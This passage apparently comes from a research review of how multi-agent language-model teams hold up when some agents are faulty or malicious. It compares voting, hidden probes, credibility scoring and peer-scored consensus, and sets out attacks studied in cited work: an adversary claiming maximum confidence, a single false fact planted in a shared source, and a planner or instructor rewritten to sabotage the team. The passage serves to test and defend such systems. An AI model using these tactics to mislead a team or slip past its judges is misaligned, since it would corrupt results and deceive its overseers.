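Individual agents did less well than the team. After the exchange, all of them were right in the complete graph, but only 42.86% were right in the chain and 28.57% in the star with a malicious centre. These figures were identical for arithmetic and safety. They depend on where the honest agent sits in the network, because the right answer reaches only its direct neighbours. An honest agent in the middle of a chain has two neighbours, so three of the seven agents end up right, while one at the tip of a star has a single neighbour, so two of the seven do. In a test with 15 agents, 14 of them faulty, the chain ended at 13.33%, or two out of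 15, as it would if the honest agent were at one end.

To use the probe, whoever runs the team needs access to the internals of every agent, including the faulty ones. This rules out models available only through a company's interface and models that attackers bring themselves. The operator also needs answers marked right or wrong for each task and each model. Llama 3's mistakes were honest, and a probe trained on them may not recognise deliberate lies.

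The probe is also less reliable than a perfect score suggests. On arithmetic test questions, it classified about 85% of answers correctly. It scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 91% of the time, and at that rate it would have about a 40% chance of succeeding on all ten questions. The perfect scores in different networks add little evidence, because they come from the same ten questions.

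Zheng and colleagues also tested a version without access to the models' internals, in which each agent states its own confidence. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, this worked on arithmetic, where most answers were right anyway. On the safety questions, the team in the complete graph got only 30% right, and the agents' accuracy in the tree fell from 20% to 9%.

The hidden probe succeeded where stated confidence failed because it was trained with information from outside the team about right and wrong answers. With such a signal, the number of faulty agents hardly matters as long as at least one agent has the right answer.

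### How the rule for combining answers moves the collapse point

The number of faulty agents a team can tolerate can vary greatly with how it combines the agents' answers. In the earlier example, five agents answer an open question, honest agents are right 80% of the time, and faulty agents collude. A "check" is any outside signal that can identify the right answer when at least one agent has given it.

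| Team accuracy by number of faulty agents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer wins | 99.5% | 97.8% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest stated confidence wins, faulty agents claim the maximum | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Check that is always right | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Check that is right nine times in ten | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.4% | 72.0% | 0% |

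The confidence row assumes that honest agents state less than maximum confidence and that their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. Accuracy collapses under a vote when a third agent becomes faulty, under stated confidence when the first does, and under a check only when no honest agents are left. An imperfect check is worse than a vote when few agents are faulty and better when many are. Its accuracy curve is also nearly flat, which can look like resistance to faults even though the check loses some accuracy from the start.

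### One agent that lies about its confidence

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) attacked the stated-confidence rule. Each team had four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one adversary. The adversary replayed a weak model's answer to a different question and claimed a confidence of 1.0.

On 100 mathematics problems, the strong agents started at about 80% accuracy, but the teams scored 35% to 43%. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the teams scored zero in all three networks tested. An adversary cannot attack the hidden probe in quite this way, because it cannot simply type in the probe's output.

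In the paper's alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, the agent that receives an answer judges it, instead of the agent that sent it. Every agent solves the problem, then scores its own answer and each neighbour's between 0 and 1. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring neighbours' answers, provided they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The experimenters set F to 3 and ran six rounds.

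Teams using this method scored 79% to 80% on the 100 mathematics problems and 77% to 83% on AIME. That is far better than the stated-confidence rule, but on the mathematics problems it only matches one strong agent's score. With seven agents, the method takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a plain vote. Its advantage over using one agent is that it works without knowing in advance which agents are strong.

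Lee and colleagues also prove a guarantee that depends on how the agents are connected. They call a network r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. For F faulty agents, the guarantee requires an (F + 1)-robust network. A network of seven agents can be at most 4-robust, so the guarantee can cover up to three faulty agents, which is more than a third of the team.

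This doesn't contradict the Byzantine generals result, because the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee is only that any answer an agent keeps will score at least as high as the worst-scored answer from a reliable agent. An agent that scores answers badly can still keep wrong ones, and honest agents may end up with different answers.

The paper includes a short curve, with one to three adversaries and 30 problems per setting. The table averages team accuracy over three networks.

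| Adversaries out of seven | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 36% | 41% | 53% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 84% | 88% | 88% |

More adversaries did not lower accuracy under either rule. Under the stated-confidence rule, a single false claim had probably already caused most of the loss. Under Self-Anchored Consensus, the steady accuracy is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because adding adversaries barely changed how many agents were wrong. Each added adversary replaced a weak GPT-3.5 agent, and on the larger set of problems those agents were already wrong about three quarters of the time. Going from one adversary to three therefore removed only about half a correct answer per question. The four strong agents also kept their majority throughout, so the experiment stopped just below the number of adversaries at which a vote would fail.

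These tests did not include a plain vote for comparison. In one test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, faced three adversaries on problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition. All four honest agents started with the right answer to every problem, so a vote before any discussion would have scored 100%. After discussion, Self-Anchored Consensus scored 93.3% and the stated-confidence rule 10%, so discussion lowered accuracy slightly even under the better rule.

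The adversary was also fairly easy to catch because it answered a different question, which looks wrong to any agent that has solved the problem. A plausible but faulty solution to the right question would be a much harder test of the scoring. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of adversary.

### Trusting agents for their past answers

A team can also weight its members by their record. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, every agent starts with the same credibility. After each question, GPT-4o mini acts as a judge. It rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Credibility then changes according to

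new credibility = old credibility × (1 + learning rate × contribution × rating)

An agent that pushes the team toward wrong answers should gradually lose influence, even if it belongs to a majority. A coordinating agent receives the credibility scores and writes the final answer.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five agents, with one to four adversaries per team, on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics. With credibility scores, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of 31%. Accuracy under the simpler rules varied more and never exceeded 24%.

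The questions come from MMLU and have four options each, so guessing would score 25%. The simpler rules did no better than that, and credibility weighting did only slightly better. A curve this close to the guessing rate has little room to fall, so its flatness is weak evidence of resistance to adversaries. There is also no score without adversaries, so the drop in accuracy can't be calculated.

On arithmetic problems with three adversaries out of five agents, a plain majority vote beat credibility weighting. The majority vote would have been wrong every time if the three adversaries had always given the same wrong answer, but some of them switched to the right answer during the discussion, so there were again fewer wrong votes than intended. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the weaker result of credibility weighting, their own method, to the judge, which often made mistakes about which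 agent had contributed what to a long calculation.

The teams' accuracy depends heavily on that judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the small Llama 3.2 model cut the best-performing team's accuracy on arithmetic by 54%. On programming problems, GPT-4o mini often rewarded broken code even though it had a reference solution and the test functions. Teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16% of these problems, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving such tasks directly to a stronger judge might be more effective.

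Weighting votes by reputation can let a smaller group of malicious agents outvote the honest ones if the malicious agents have good records. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten agents finding the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records answer (3, 1). If each malicious agent has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest one, the three outvote the seven. The collapse point then falls from half of the team to less than a third.

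MiniRep is meant to prevent this by checking the current answers as well as the record. A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, a second program looks for signs of manipulation, and a cap limits the combined weight of agents that share a model. Zhang and colleagues tested it under seven kinds of attack, with three of the ten agents malicious.

| Accuracy on mathematics problems | No attack | Average under attack |
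|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 59.25% | 54.37% |
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% |

MiniRep's advantage was 7.5 points without an attack and 7.6 points with one. It seems to be better at choosing answers in general, since the attacks lowered its score about as much as its competitors' scores. On programming, it led by only 0.23 points under attack (78.15% against 77.92%) and scored 1.75 points less than a plain vote without an attack. Because the number of malicious agents never changed, these results cannot show how many would make accuracy collapse.

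### Agreement when any answer will do

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) measured agreement among honest agents, which none of these other experiments does. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one number. In every round, each agent sent a number and a reason to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop. It counted as a success if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had reason to prefer one number over another.

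Even when none of the agents was faulty, they reached agreement in only 41.6% of games. The larger of two Qwen models succeeded in 67.4% of these games and the smaller in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16.

The task is trivial for a program. All agents see the same list of numbers, so if each one picks the lowest, they agree after one exchange. Language-model agents have to invent such a rule and guess that the others will follow it.

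Agents found it harder to agree when their instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present. In games where every agent was honest, the larger model succeeded 59.1% of the time with this warning and 75.4% without it. A similar warning barely affected Huang's coding team, possibly because a coding agent can test a suspicious function, while an agent in this game has no way to test a number.

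Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Agreement became rarer still, and they report that success collapsed with even one malicious agent. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid result.

Two features of the game probably made these delays worse. The stopping rule counts malicious agents' votes, so if they always vote to continue, the game can still stop when there is one malicious agent and up to two honest agents also vote to continue. With three or four malicious agents, it can stop only if every honest agent votes to stop. The instructions to honest agents are also inconsistent. One line states that "ALL agents must propose the SAME value" to win, but a later line requires this only of honest agents. An agent that follows the first line will wait for a malicious agent to agree until time runs out.

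The one-third limit allows up to three malicious agents in a group of 11 or 12, so the groups with one, two or three were all within it. The malicious agents also could not send different messages to different recipients, which makes agreement easier. Known algorithms guarantee agreement under these conditions, but only if the honest agents follow them exactly rather than improvise their own procedure. A developer who needs agreement would do better to have a program collect the proposals and apply a fixed rule to them.

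## Faults that reach the whole team through shared inputs, planners or hand-offs

The number of faulty agents predicts a team's accuracy well only if the agents do the same job and get their information separately. When several agents read the same document or follow the same plan, a single fault in that document or plan can mislead all of them.

A shared source weakens a vote in the same way that shared mistakes do. If each source is wrong 20% of the time and misleads every agent that reads it, a majority vote of five agents on a two-option question is right 94.2% of the time when each agent reads a separate source, but only 80% of the time when all five read the same one. With 25 agents, accuracy rises above 99.9% with separate sources but stays at 80% with a shared one.

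### Faulty planners and instructors

A planner's mistake can affect every agent that works from the plan. Huang and colleagues looked for this effect in AgentVerse, where a planner sets the direction, a solver works out the answer and a critic checks it. They first made only the solver faulty, then added a second faulty agent. The table gives accuracy on 50 mathematics questions, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

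| Faulty agents | Injected errors | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% (14) | 28% (14) |
| Solver | 20% (10) | 16% (8) |
| Solver and critic | 14% (7) | 14% (7) |
| Solver and planner | 12% (6) | 2% (1) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the planner matters most, because the other agents build on its plan. The results with injected errors hardly support this, since 14% and 12% differ by one question. Under rewritten instructions, 14% and 2% differ by six questions. Even if the faulty planner lost the team six questions and gained it none, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in 32. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from one small test.

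The planner may matter more when its instructions are rewritten, because it can build the whole plan around a mistake. AutoInject corrupts only a fifth of the sentences in a message by default, which could leave much of the plan usable. Huang and colleagues never made only the planner faulty, so its effect is hard to separate from that of combining it with a faulty solver. Testing each agent alone and in each pair would separate the two.

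They also compared faulty instructors with faulty workers on the HumanEval coding problems. In Camel, the instructor is the "user" agent and the worker is the "assistant". In MetaGPT, the instructor is the product manager and the worker is the code engineer.

| Accuracy (%) | No faults | Faulty instructor | Faulty worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 62.2 | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| MetaGPT | 50.0 | 22.0 | 26.8 |

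A faulty instructor lowered accuracy more than the other kind of faulty agent in both teams, but only by 4 to 5 points, which is about one standard error if the two sets of runs are independent. Either kind cut each team's accuracy by about half or more, so which agent was faulty made a fairly small difference.

Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of rewritten instructions, but the two worker scores match those they report for AutoInject at its default rates. If those scores do come from AutoInject, the comparison changes both the faulty agent and the method of making it faulty. The true gap could be wider, because AutoInject lowered scores by about 6 points more than rewritten instructions did across the six coding teams.

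Camel's user agent is especially influential because it both instructs the assistant and gives the team's final result. Making it faulty therefore corrupts both the instructions and the last check. The assistant's prompt tells it to decline an instruction for physical, moral or legal reasons, or if the task is beyond its ability, but doesn't mention instructions that are wrong. The debate experiments show a more extreme case of the same problem, in which a compromised orchestrator made the team fail every question.

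### One false fact in a shared source

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a factual error lowered teams' accuracy by 16 to 27 points when every agent received it, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A language model created each error by changing a name, relation, date or quantity and leaving the rest of the text alone.

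The six team designs were a chain, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback, and a mesh in which the agents message one another. Accuracy was lower with the shared error than with the local one in every combination of model and design.

The largest of the three Qwen models had the highest accuracy without the error in every team design, but the shared error still lowered its teams' accuracy by 21 to 33 points. This may be partly because they had more correct answers to lose.

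Team design seems to matter even when every agent reads the same error. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the mesh's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%, while the feedback team's fell only from 34% to 28%. An agent in a mesh can read the false fact in the source and again in its teammates' messages, which may make the fact more convincing. Yu and colleagues do not clearly state how many questions these scores cover. If there were 50, the mesh got 15 fewer answers right, which is unlikely to be chance, but the feedback team got only three fewer right, which could easily be chance.

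The shared error also reached more agents, so the comparison can't separate the harm of misleading more agents from the harm of misleading them all in the same way. A third condition, in which every agent receives a different false fact, would separate these effects. If teams did much better with different errors, the main danger would be that the agents agree on the same mistake.

### Noisy questions and many voters

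All the agents receive the same question, so it is a shared input. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested whether taking more votes could make up for typing errors in the question. One model answered each question up to 25 times, and the most common answer became the final one. The test covered six freely available models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics problems.

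They corrupted the questions in three ways: inserting random punctuation marks equal in number to 10%, 30% or 50% of the question's length, replacing words with real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, and introducing typing errors chosen to mislead a model.

In one of their examples, a misspelling changed how the model read a problem. In the original problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four to bake muffins, and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. In the misspelt version, "She eats three for breakfast" became "The eats three por breakfast". The model decided that the ducks ate three eggs, treated the muffins as irrelevant, and answered $26.

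Averaged over all models, problem sets and types of noise, accuracy rose from 65.8% with one voter to 77.4% with 25. Most of the gain came from the first five voters. But the Wikipedia misspellings lowered accuracy by about 8 points regardless of the number of voters. Even with 25 voters, the misspellings typically turned more than 10% of the originally correct answers into wrong ones.

Extra voters did help against punctuation noise. With five voters, the loss from 10% noise was negligible for most models, and teams recovered much of the accuracy lost at 30% and 50%. On the hardest problems, which came from the MATH set of competition questions, some loss remained under every type of noise. The claim that more agents don't close the gap is true for real misspellings and hard problems, but too strong for punctuation noise on easier problems.

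A calculation shows why voting might help with one kind of noise and not another. Suppose each voter is right on 80% of clean two-option questions, and noise lowers this to 73.6%. The noise could either make every voter misread the same 8% of questions or make each voter slightly less reliable, independently of the others.

| Accuracy | 1 voter | 5 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean questions | 80.0% | 94.2% | nearly 100% |
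| All voters misread the same 8% | 73.6% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| Each voter is less reliable | 73.6% | 88.1% | about 99% |

If the voters share their misreadings, adding voters raises accuracy but widens the gap from 6.4 to 8 points, and the attack success rate stays at 8%. If their extra errors are independent, the gap almost disappears. Real misspellings seem to behave more like shared misreadings, and light punctuation more like independent errors.

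This agrees with Alavi and colleagues' explanation that noise pushes all the voters toward the same wrong answer, but they did not measure how often the voters' mistakes matched. A useful further test would be to give each voter a differently misspelt copy of the question. If that closed the gap, the shared text would be part of the cause, not just the models' difficulty with misspellings.

### Wrong messages that replace right answers

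A teammate's message can cause an agent to fail even when the agent has good evidence. Gong, Zhang and colleagues studied this in a team of two agents in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026). The first agent drafted an answer. The second received the draft along with reliable evidence, such as the relevant passages or a database description, and gave the final answer.

For each question, they compared the second agent's answer when it saw the draft with its answer when it saw a neutral placeholder instead. They used five models as the second agent and five question sets covering database queries, factual questions and reading comprehension. They counted a question as one the second agent could solve alone if the agent answered it correctly in at least two of three attempts without the draft.

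Counting each model separately, the second agent solved 2,667 questions alone but failed on 297 of them (11.1%) when it saw the draft. This failure rate varied widely across the 25 combinations of model and question set, with a high of 32%.

The calculation behind the 32% in Gong and colleagues' abstract includes questions with correct drafts, although the abstract presents the figure as the effect of incorrect messages. The first agent was wrong on about 300 of the 750 questions, so the five receiving models saw only about 1,500 wrong drafts in total, far fewer than 2,667. The risk from a wrong draft must therefore be higher than the overall 11.1%. GPT-4o mini wrote wrong drafts for 92 of the database queries. A second GPT-4o mini agent answered 17 of those 92 queries correctly when the draft was hidden, but got 11 of those 17 wrong when it saw the draft.

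The second agent usually copied the mistake. In 77 of 82 cases that Gong and colleagues checked, its new answer matched the draft's wrong answer. They also reversed the conclusions of some drafts without changing the evidence. In all 11 combinations they tested, making a correct draft wrong lowered accuracy and making a wrong draft correct raised it.

Several other explanations fit the results poorly. Agents lost far fewer correct answers when they made an extra attempt without a draft. On the database queries, GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct answers with the draft and two without it. Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no measurable difference, and having the second agent answer before reading a wrong draft did not help either. In a sample of 60 reasoning traces from failed cases, the agents almost always cited the correct evidence but still adopted the wrong answer.

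The chain formula assumes that the next agent repairs an error with some fixed probability. An agent's accuracy when working alone is a poor estimate of that probability, because seeing the error can make the agent repeat it.

Average accuracy can hide this harm. When the second agent had its own evidence, drafts changed its accuracy by an average of −0.6 points (95% interval −4.1 to +3.3), because correct drafts raised it about as much as wrong drafts lowered it.

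Removing every draft would therefore be a poor solution. A filter that removes suspicious drafts helps only if enough of the drafts it removes are wrong. Gong and colleagues estimate that more than about 66% of the removed drafts must be wrong on the database queries, where 61% of all drafts were wrong, and more than about 94% on a set of factual questions, where 13% of all drafts were wrong. These estimates come from agents with nearly ideal evidence and questions with short, checkable answers, so the thresholds could be quite different in other settings.

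### Lost and damaged messages

A correct message can also fail to arrive, or arrive with parts missing. Zhou and colleagues applied 15,882 such faults to teams working on 100 tasks, which included online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. The teams failed in 80.2% of the affected runs. The chain with a second path (Flat in the paper) succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the plain chain (Sequential) and 3.2% for the supervisor with one worker (Hierarchical).

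The 80.2% is roughly the average failure rate of these three teams, so it would change with a different mix of teams. For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues used a stricter measure than accuracy, which required the result to rest on the evidence the team was supposed to deliver. In one run on a discussion forum, a correct answer counted as a failure because the message was missing three required pieces of evidence.

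The large gap between the teams depends on where the faults occurred. In all three teams, a worker collects evidence and passes it on for checking. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected this hand-off, which the Flat team's second path bypasses. These faults removed the evidence, delayed it past a deadline, deleted part of it, falsified it, or replaced it with an old message. The sixth type removed the request that tells the worker what to do.

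The Flat team's success rate was about 66.5 points higher than either other team's when the evidence was lost at the hand-off, and 41 to 42 points higher when the evidence was falsified. When a fault occurred earlier, before the worker had produced the evidence, the teams differed by less than 0.7 points. An experiment that injected faults only at those earlier stages would have shown almost no effect of team structure.

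A lost message also matters less if the team can get the information again. The next table shows this for website administration with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model. It includes only cases that the teams completed successfully without faults.

| Success rate when a message is lost | Request to worker | Result from a tool | Evidence for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
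| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The worker in these tasks uses its tools repeatedly, so it can often recover a lost tool result. The Sequential and Hierarchical teams lost such a result in 110 runs. They obtained another table of data afterwards in 82 of these runs and succeeded in 74 of those 82. They failed in all 28 runs where they did not obtain another table. The worker has finished using its tools by the time the evidence goes to the deciding agent. In the 110 matching runs where that message was lost, the teams made no further tool calls and failed every time.

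Losing the request or the tool result did much more harm on tasks without such a loop. No team succeeded at the forum, software or office tasks after either loss. The effect of a given message error rate can therefore range from almost none to complete failure, depending on the workflow.

A damaged message can be worse than a missing one. On the software tasks, the Flat team succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, when the evidence message was lost entirely, but failed every time when only part of it was missing. The two results come from somewhat different selections of runs, but the gap is very large. The deciding agent probably uses the direct copy when nothing else arrives, but may rely on the incomplete message when it receives both.

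In a matched set of runs, the second path reduced the overall failure rate from about 95% to 32%, but it did little to prevent silent failures, which give no immediate warning. These occurred in 16.6% of all runs, compared with 17.6% for the plain chain, and made up about half of the remaining failures.

### When a second path helps

Zhou found that a supervisor did no better than a chain, but Huang and colleagues found that teams with a leader or judge were the most robust. This also held with a different model, Llama 3.1 70B. With rewritten instructions, teams with a leader lost 9.2 points, teams of peers lost 37.8 and chains lost 61.9. With injected errors, teams with a leader lost 20.5 points, teams of peers lost 40.2 and chains lost 35.1.

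The two studies agree better when teams are compared by the information the deciding agent receives instead of by name. In both, the most robust teams gave that agent information that the fault had not reached. Huang and colleagues attribute their most robust team's advantage to a leader who sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same job. In Zhou's study, the supervisor sees only one version, while the deciding agent in the team called Flat has a second.

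Another of Huang's tests gives weaker support for leaders. On the mathematics questions, the accuracy of a leader with three workers fell from 36% to 30% under rewritten instructions and to 28% with injected errors. The accuracy of four agents who all exchanged answers fell from 28% to 20% and 16%, respectively. The team with a leader was more accurate throughout, but the team without one lost only one or two more questions, too few to show that a leader limits the damage.

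A second path can carry either a copy of the same work or a separate attempt at the task. Zhou's Flat team uses a copy, which protects against lost messages, but if the worker makes a mistake, both paths deliver it. The second debater in Huang's MAD team writes its own function, so it can also protect against a faulty worker. That protection is much weaker if both debaters read the same false source or make the same mistakes.

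Zhou and colleagues tested how far a second path can help by applying the same fault to more and more deliveries. Some runs had protection that resends lost messages, checks the evidence and requests it again if something is wrong. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 18, first without this protection and then with it.

| Deliveries affected | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence hand-off | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
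| First hand-off and all repeat deliveries | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Asking for the evidence again helped the chain recover only when the repeat delivery was safe. The Flat team didn't need this protection until the fault also reached its direct path, and then asking again didn't help. The worker had still completed the task successfully in those runs, but the deciding agent received no reliable evidence of this.

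## Coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation compared

Experiments on coding, debate and arithmetic teams mostly used different faults in different amounts, so comparing their losses in accuracy doesn't show which task is most fragile. Only one known experiment put the same faults into teams working on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Huang, Zhou and colleagues described an early version in *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* (2024) and extended it for their 2025 paper.

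### Average losses by task

The coding test is HumanEval, and the mathematics test is CIAR, a set of arithmetic questions with hidden traps. In one example, a single agent averages speeds of 1 and 3 metres per second and gets 1, while a Camel team gets 2. Huang and colleagues count 2 as correct, which it is if each speed lasts for the same time. If each speed covers the same distance, the average is 1.5.

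For translation, the teams translate ambiguous Chinese sentences from the CommonMT dataset into English. One sentence contains a phrase that literally means "pull into water" but refers to drawing someone into wrongdoing. A program called BLEURT scores how close each translation is to a reference translation. For text evaluation, the teams compare pairs of chatbot answers from the FairEval dataset and decide which is better or whether they tie. A verdict is correct if it matches the human verdict.

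| Task | Items | Score | Teams | Average drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 164 | functions that pass all tests | 6 | 22.56 | about 31% |
| Mathematics | 50 | right answers | 4 | 9.89 | about 24% |
| Text evaluation | 80 | verdicts that match the human one | 4 | 5.42 | about 10% |
| Translation | 100 | average BLEURT grade | 4 | 4.70 | about 7% |

The averages cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o teams, with both rewritten instructions and injected errors. The last column is each drop divided by the clean average, calculated from the published scores.

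Coding teams lose 2.3 times as many points as mathematics teams, but only about 1.3 times as large a share of their clean score. The difference in shares is too small to rank the two tasks, because it would have disappeared if the mathematics teams had got about one and a half more of the 50 questions wrong on average.

The order of the tasks also depends on how the experimenters made the agent faulty. With GPT-3.5, mathematics lost a larger share of its score than coding when they rewrote the agent's instructions, but when they injected errors, coding lost 40% and mathematics 16%.

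The coding average also includes two teams, Self-collab and SPP, that did not attempt the other tasks. For GPT-3.5 with injected errors, leaving them out reduces the coding loss from 25.6 to 22.0 points, which is 36% of the clean score. This is still far more than the loss in mathematics, so the choice of teams explains only a little of the gap.

One sentence in the 2024 version of the paper ranks the tasks backwards. It lists coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation "from least to most vulnerable", but then explains that even minor errors do serious damage to coding and mathematics. Reversing the list would not fully correct the ranking, because text evaluation lost slightly more than translation in the later results.

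### How the scoring affects the ranking

On HumanEval, a function that fails one test out of eight scores the same as one that doesn't run. BLEURT gives partial credit, so a translation with one badly wrong phrase can keep most of its score.

Suppose 100 translations have an average grade of 70, and a fault makes the key phrase wrong in 20 of them. If each of those 20 loses 15 points, the average falls by 3 points, to 67. If a human reader instead marked each translation right or wrong by its key phrase, and all 20 had been right before, accuracy would fall by 20 points, almost seven times as much for the same errors.

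Translation therefore probably appears resilient partly because of how it is scored. A fairer comparison would count how many translations still get the ambiguous phrase right, or grade each function by the share of tests it passes.

Text evaluation scores have little room to fall, because random guessing among three possible verdicts would be right about 33% of the time and the clean teams averaged only a little over 50%. The 5.42-point drop removes roughly a quarter of their advantage over guessing. By that measure, text evaluation is about as fragile as mathematics, where a guess is almost never right.

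Some evidence from other tasks suggests that the number of possible answers affects how far accuracy falls. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) put one wrong step and a wrong answer into the first message of a chain, using mathematics and six other kinds of reasoning problem. Accuracy collapsed on problems that required tracking a changing situation but barely changed on those with only two possible answers. However, the injected step was designed for numerical problems, and Bu and colleagues acknowledge that it was a weaker fault in messages without numbers.

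The same error rate can corrupt different amounts of the final answer in different tasks. At its default rate, AutoInject corrupts two lines of a ten-line function, and those lines are part of the answer. In translation, Camel instructs the assistant to give an explanation followed by the translation, so an injected error may fall in a sentence of explanation and leave the translation intact.

### Fragile tasks and protective teams

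Accuracy on a task can fall only slightly because errors do little harm or because the team catches them. Huang and colleagues' results for single agents help to separate these explanations. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 lost when errors were injected.

| Task | Single agent | Team average | Reduction in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 43.17 | 25.58 | 41% |
| Mathematics | 6.00 | 4.89 | 19% |
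| Translation | 7.34 | 2.24 | 69% |
| Text evaluation | 8.75 | 3.59 | 59% |

Injected errors cut the share of coding problems a single agent solved from 58% to about 15%. All six teams lost less, from 8.5 percentage points for MAD to 35.3 for Self-collab, which is good evidence that working in a team reduced the damage.

In mathematics, there is almost no evidence that teams helped. With injected errors, the single agent answered three fewer of the 50 questions correctly, and the average team answered about two and a half fewer. The losses were probably small because GPT-3.5 could answer so few of the questions to begin with. Teams without injected errors averaged only about 30%, so many of the errors must have landed in solutions that were already wrong.

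Teams appear to give the most protection in translation and text evaluation, but their advantage over a single agent there is only about 5 points. In text evaluation, the single agent lost seven verdicts out of 80 and the average team lost about three. A difference of about four verdicts could easily be chance, and expressing it as a percentage reduction exaggerates it.

The comparison also gives teams an advantage that doesn't depend on noticing errors. A single agent's only message is its answer, so an injected error appears directly in the result. In a team, AutoInject leaves the final message unaltered to give the other agents a chance to recover. A judge can also choose another agent's undamaged answer without finding the error. The reduction in the loss therefore measures all the protection a team provides, including protection that doesn't come from repairing errors.

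### Repair depends on seeing the original problem

A later agent can repair an error only if it has enough information to find the right answer. Bu and colleagues tested this on 120 arithmetic word problems, using chains of four agents. The first agent extracted the relevant facts, the second set up the calculation, the third carried it out, and the fourth formatted the answer. The experimenters put the same kind of error into the first agent's output on every problem.

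In one version, each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. In another, all three later agents also saw the original problem. The table shows how much accuracy each faulty chain lost, as a share of the accuracy of a clean chain with the same access to the problem.

| Relative drop | Previous message only | Original problem also visible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 29% |
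| Phi-4 | 77% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 4% |

For three of the four models, the relative drop in accuracy on the same problems shrank by more than half. This difference is much larger than that between coding and mathematics in Huang's averages. Llama's losses were too small to distinguish from zero, partly because its clean chain solved only 20% of the problems when later agents couldn't see the problems.

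Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the second agent, which received the damaged message. With Qwen3-14B, this added about 60 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to a process that used about 918 per problem. Showing the problem to the other two agents as well did not clearly add protection.

Passing along all the earlier messages was not an adequate substitute for showing later agents the original problem. The error was already in the first message, so later agents received more of the damaged work without the problem they needed to check it. When all the agents could see the original problem, adding the earlier messages made no detectable difference for three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points.

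An extra inspector also helped only if it was given the problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with such an inspector than with one that saw only the agents' work. With both Qwen models, the inspector that saw only the work did not change the outcome of any question. In chains without faults, this inspector lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama. The inspector in Huang's coding experiment received the conversation history, so its success doesn't show that an inspector without that information would work.

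Better recovery doesn't necessarily make a team worth using. Without faults, the chains whose later agents couldn't see the problem scored 57%, 69%, 83% and 20%, in the order of the table. One direct call to the same model scored 83%, 82%, 78% and 52%. Only Phi-4's chain scored higher than its direct call, and that difference could be chance. Developers rarely hide the original problem this strictly, so these chains are closer to a worst case than to a typical product.

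### Why translation is not always safe

GPT-4o's translation teams had an average BLEURT score of 71.18 without faults and 71.09 with injected errors. With rewritten instructions, the average fell to 58.69. If the two models and two methods count equally, this drop accounts for about two thirds of translation's average drop of 4.70 points. Without it, the average would be about 2.1 points.

A likely reason is that GPT-4o followed the sabotage instructions well, and an agent told to mistranslate a sentence can change the phrase that matters, whereas AutoInject doesn't choose its errors strategically. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 also wrote the errors injected into the GPT-4o teams, so the stronger model may have spotted them easily.

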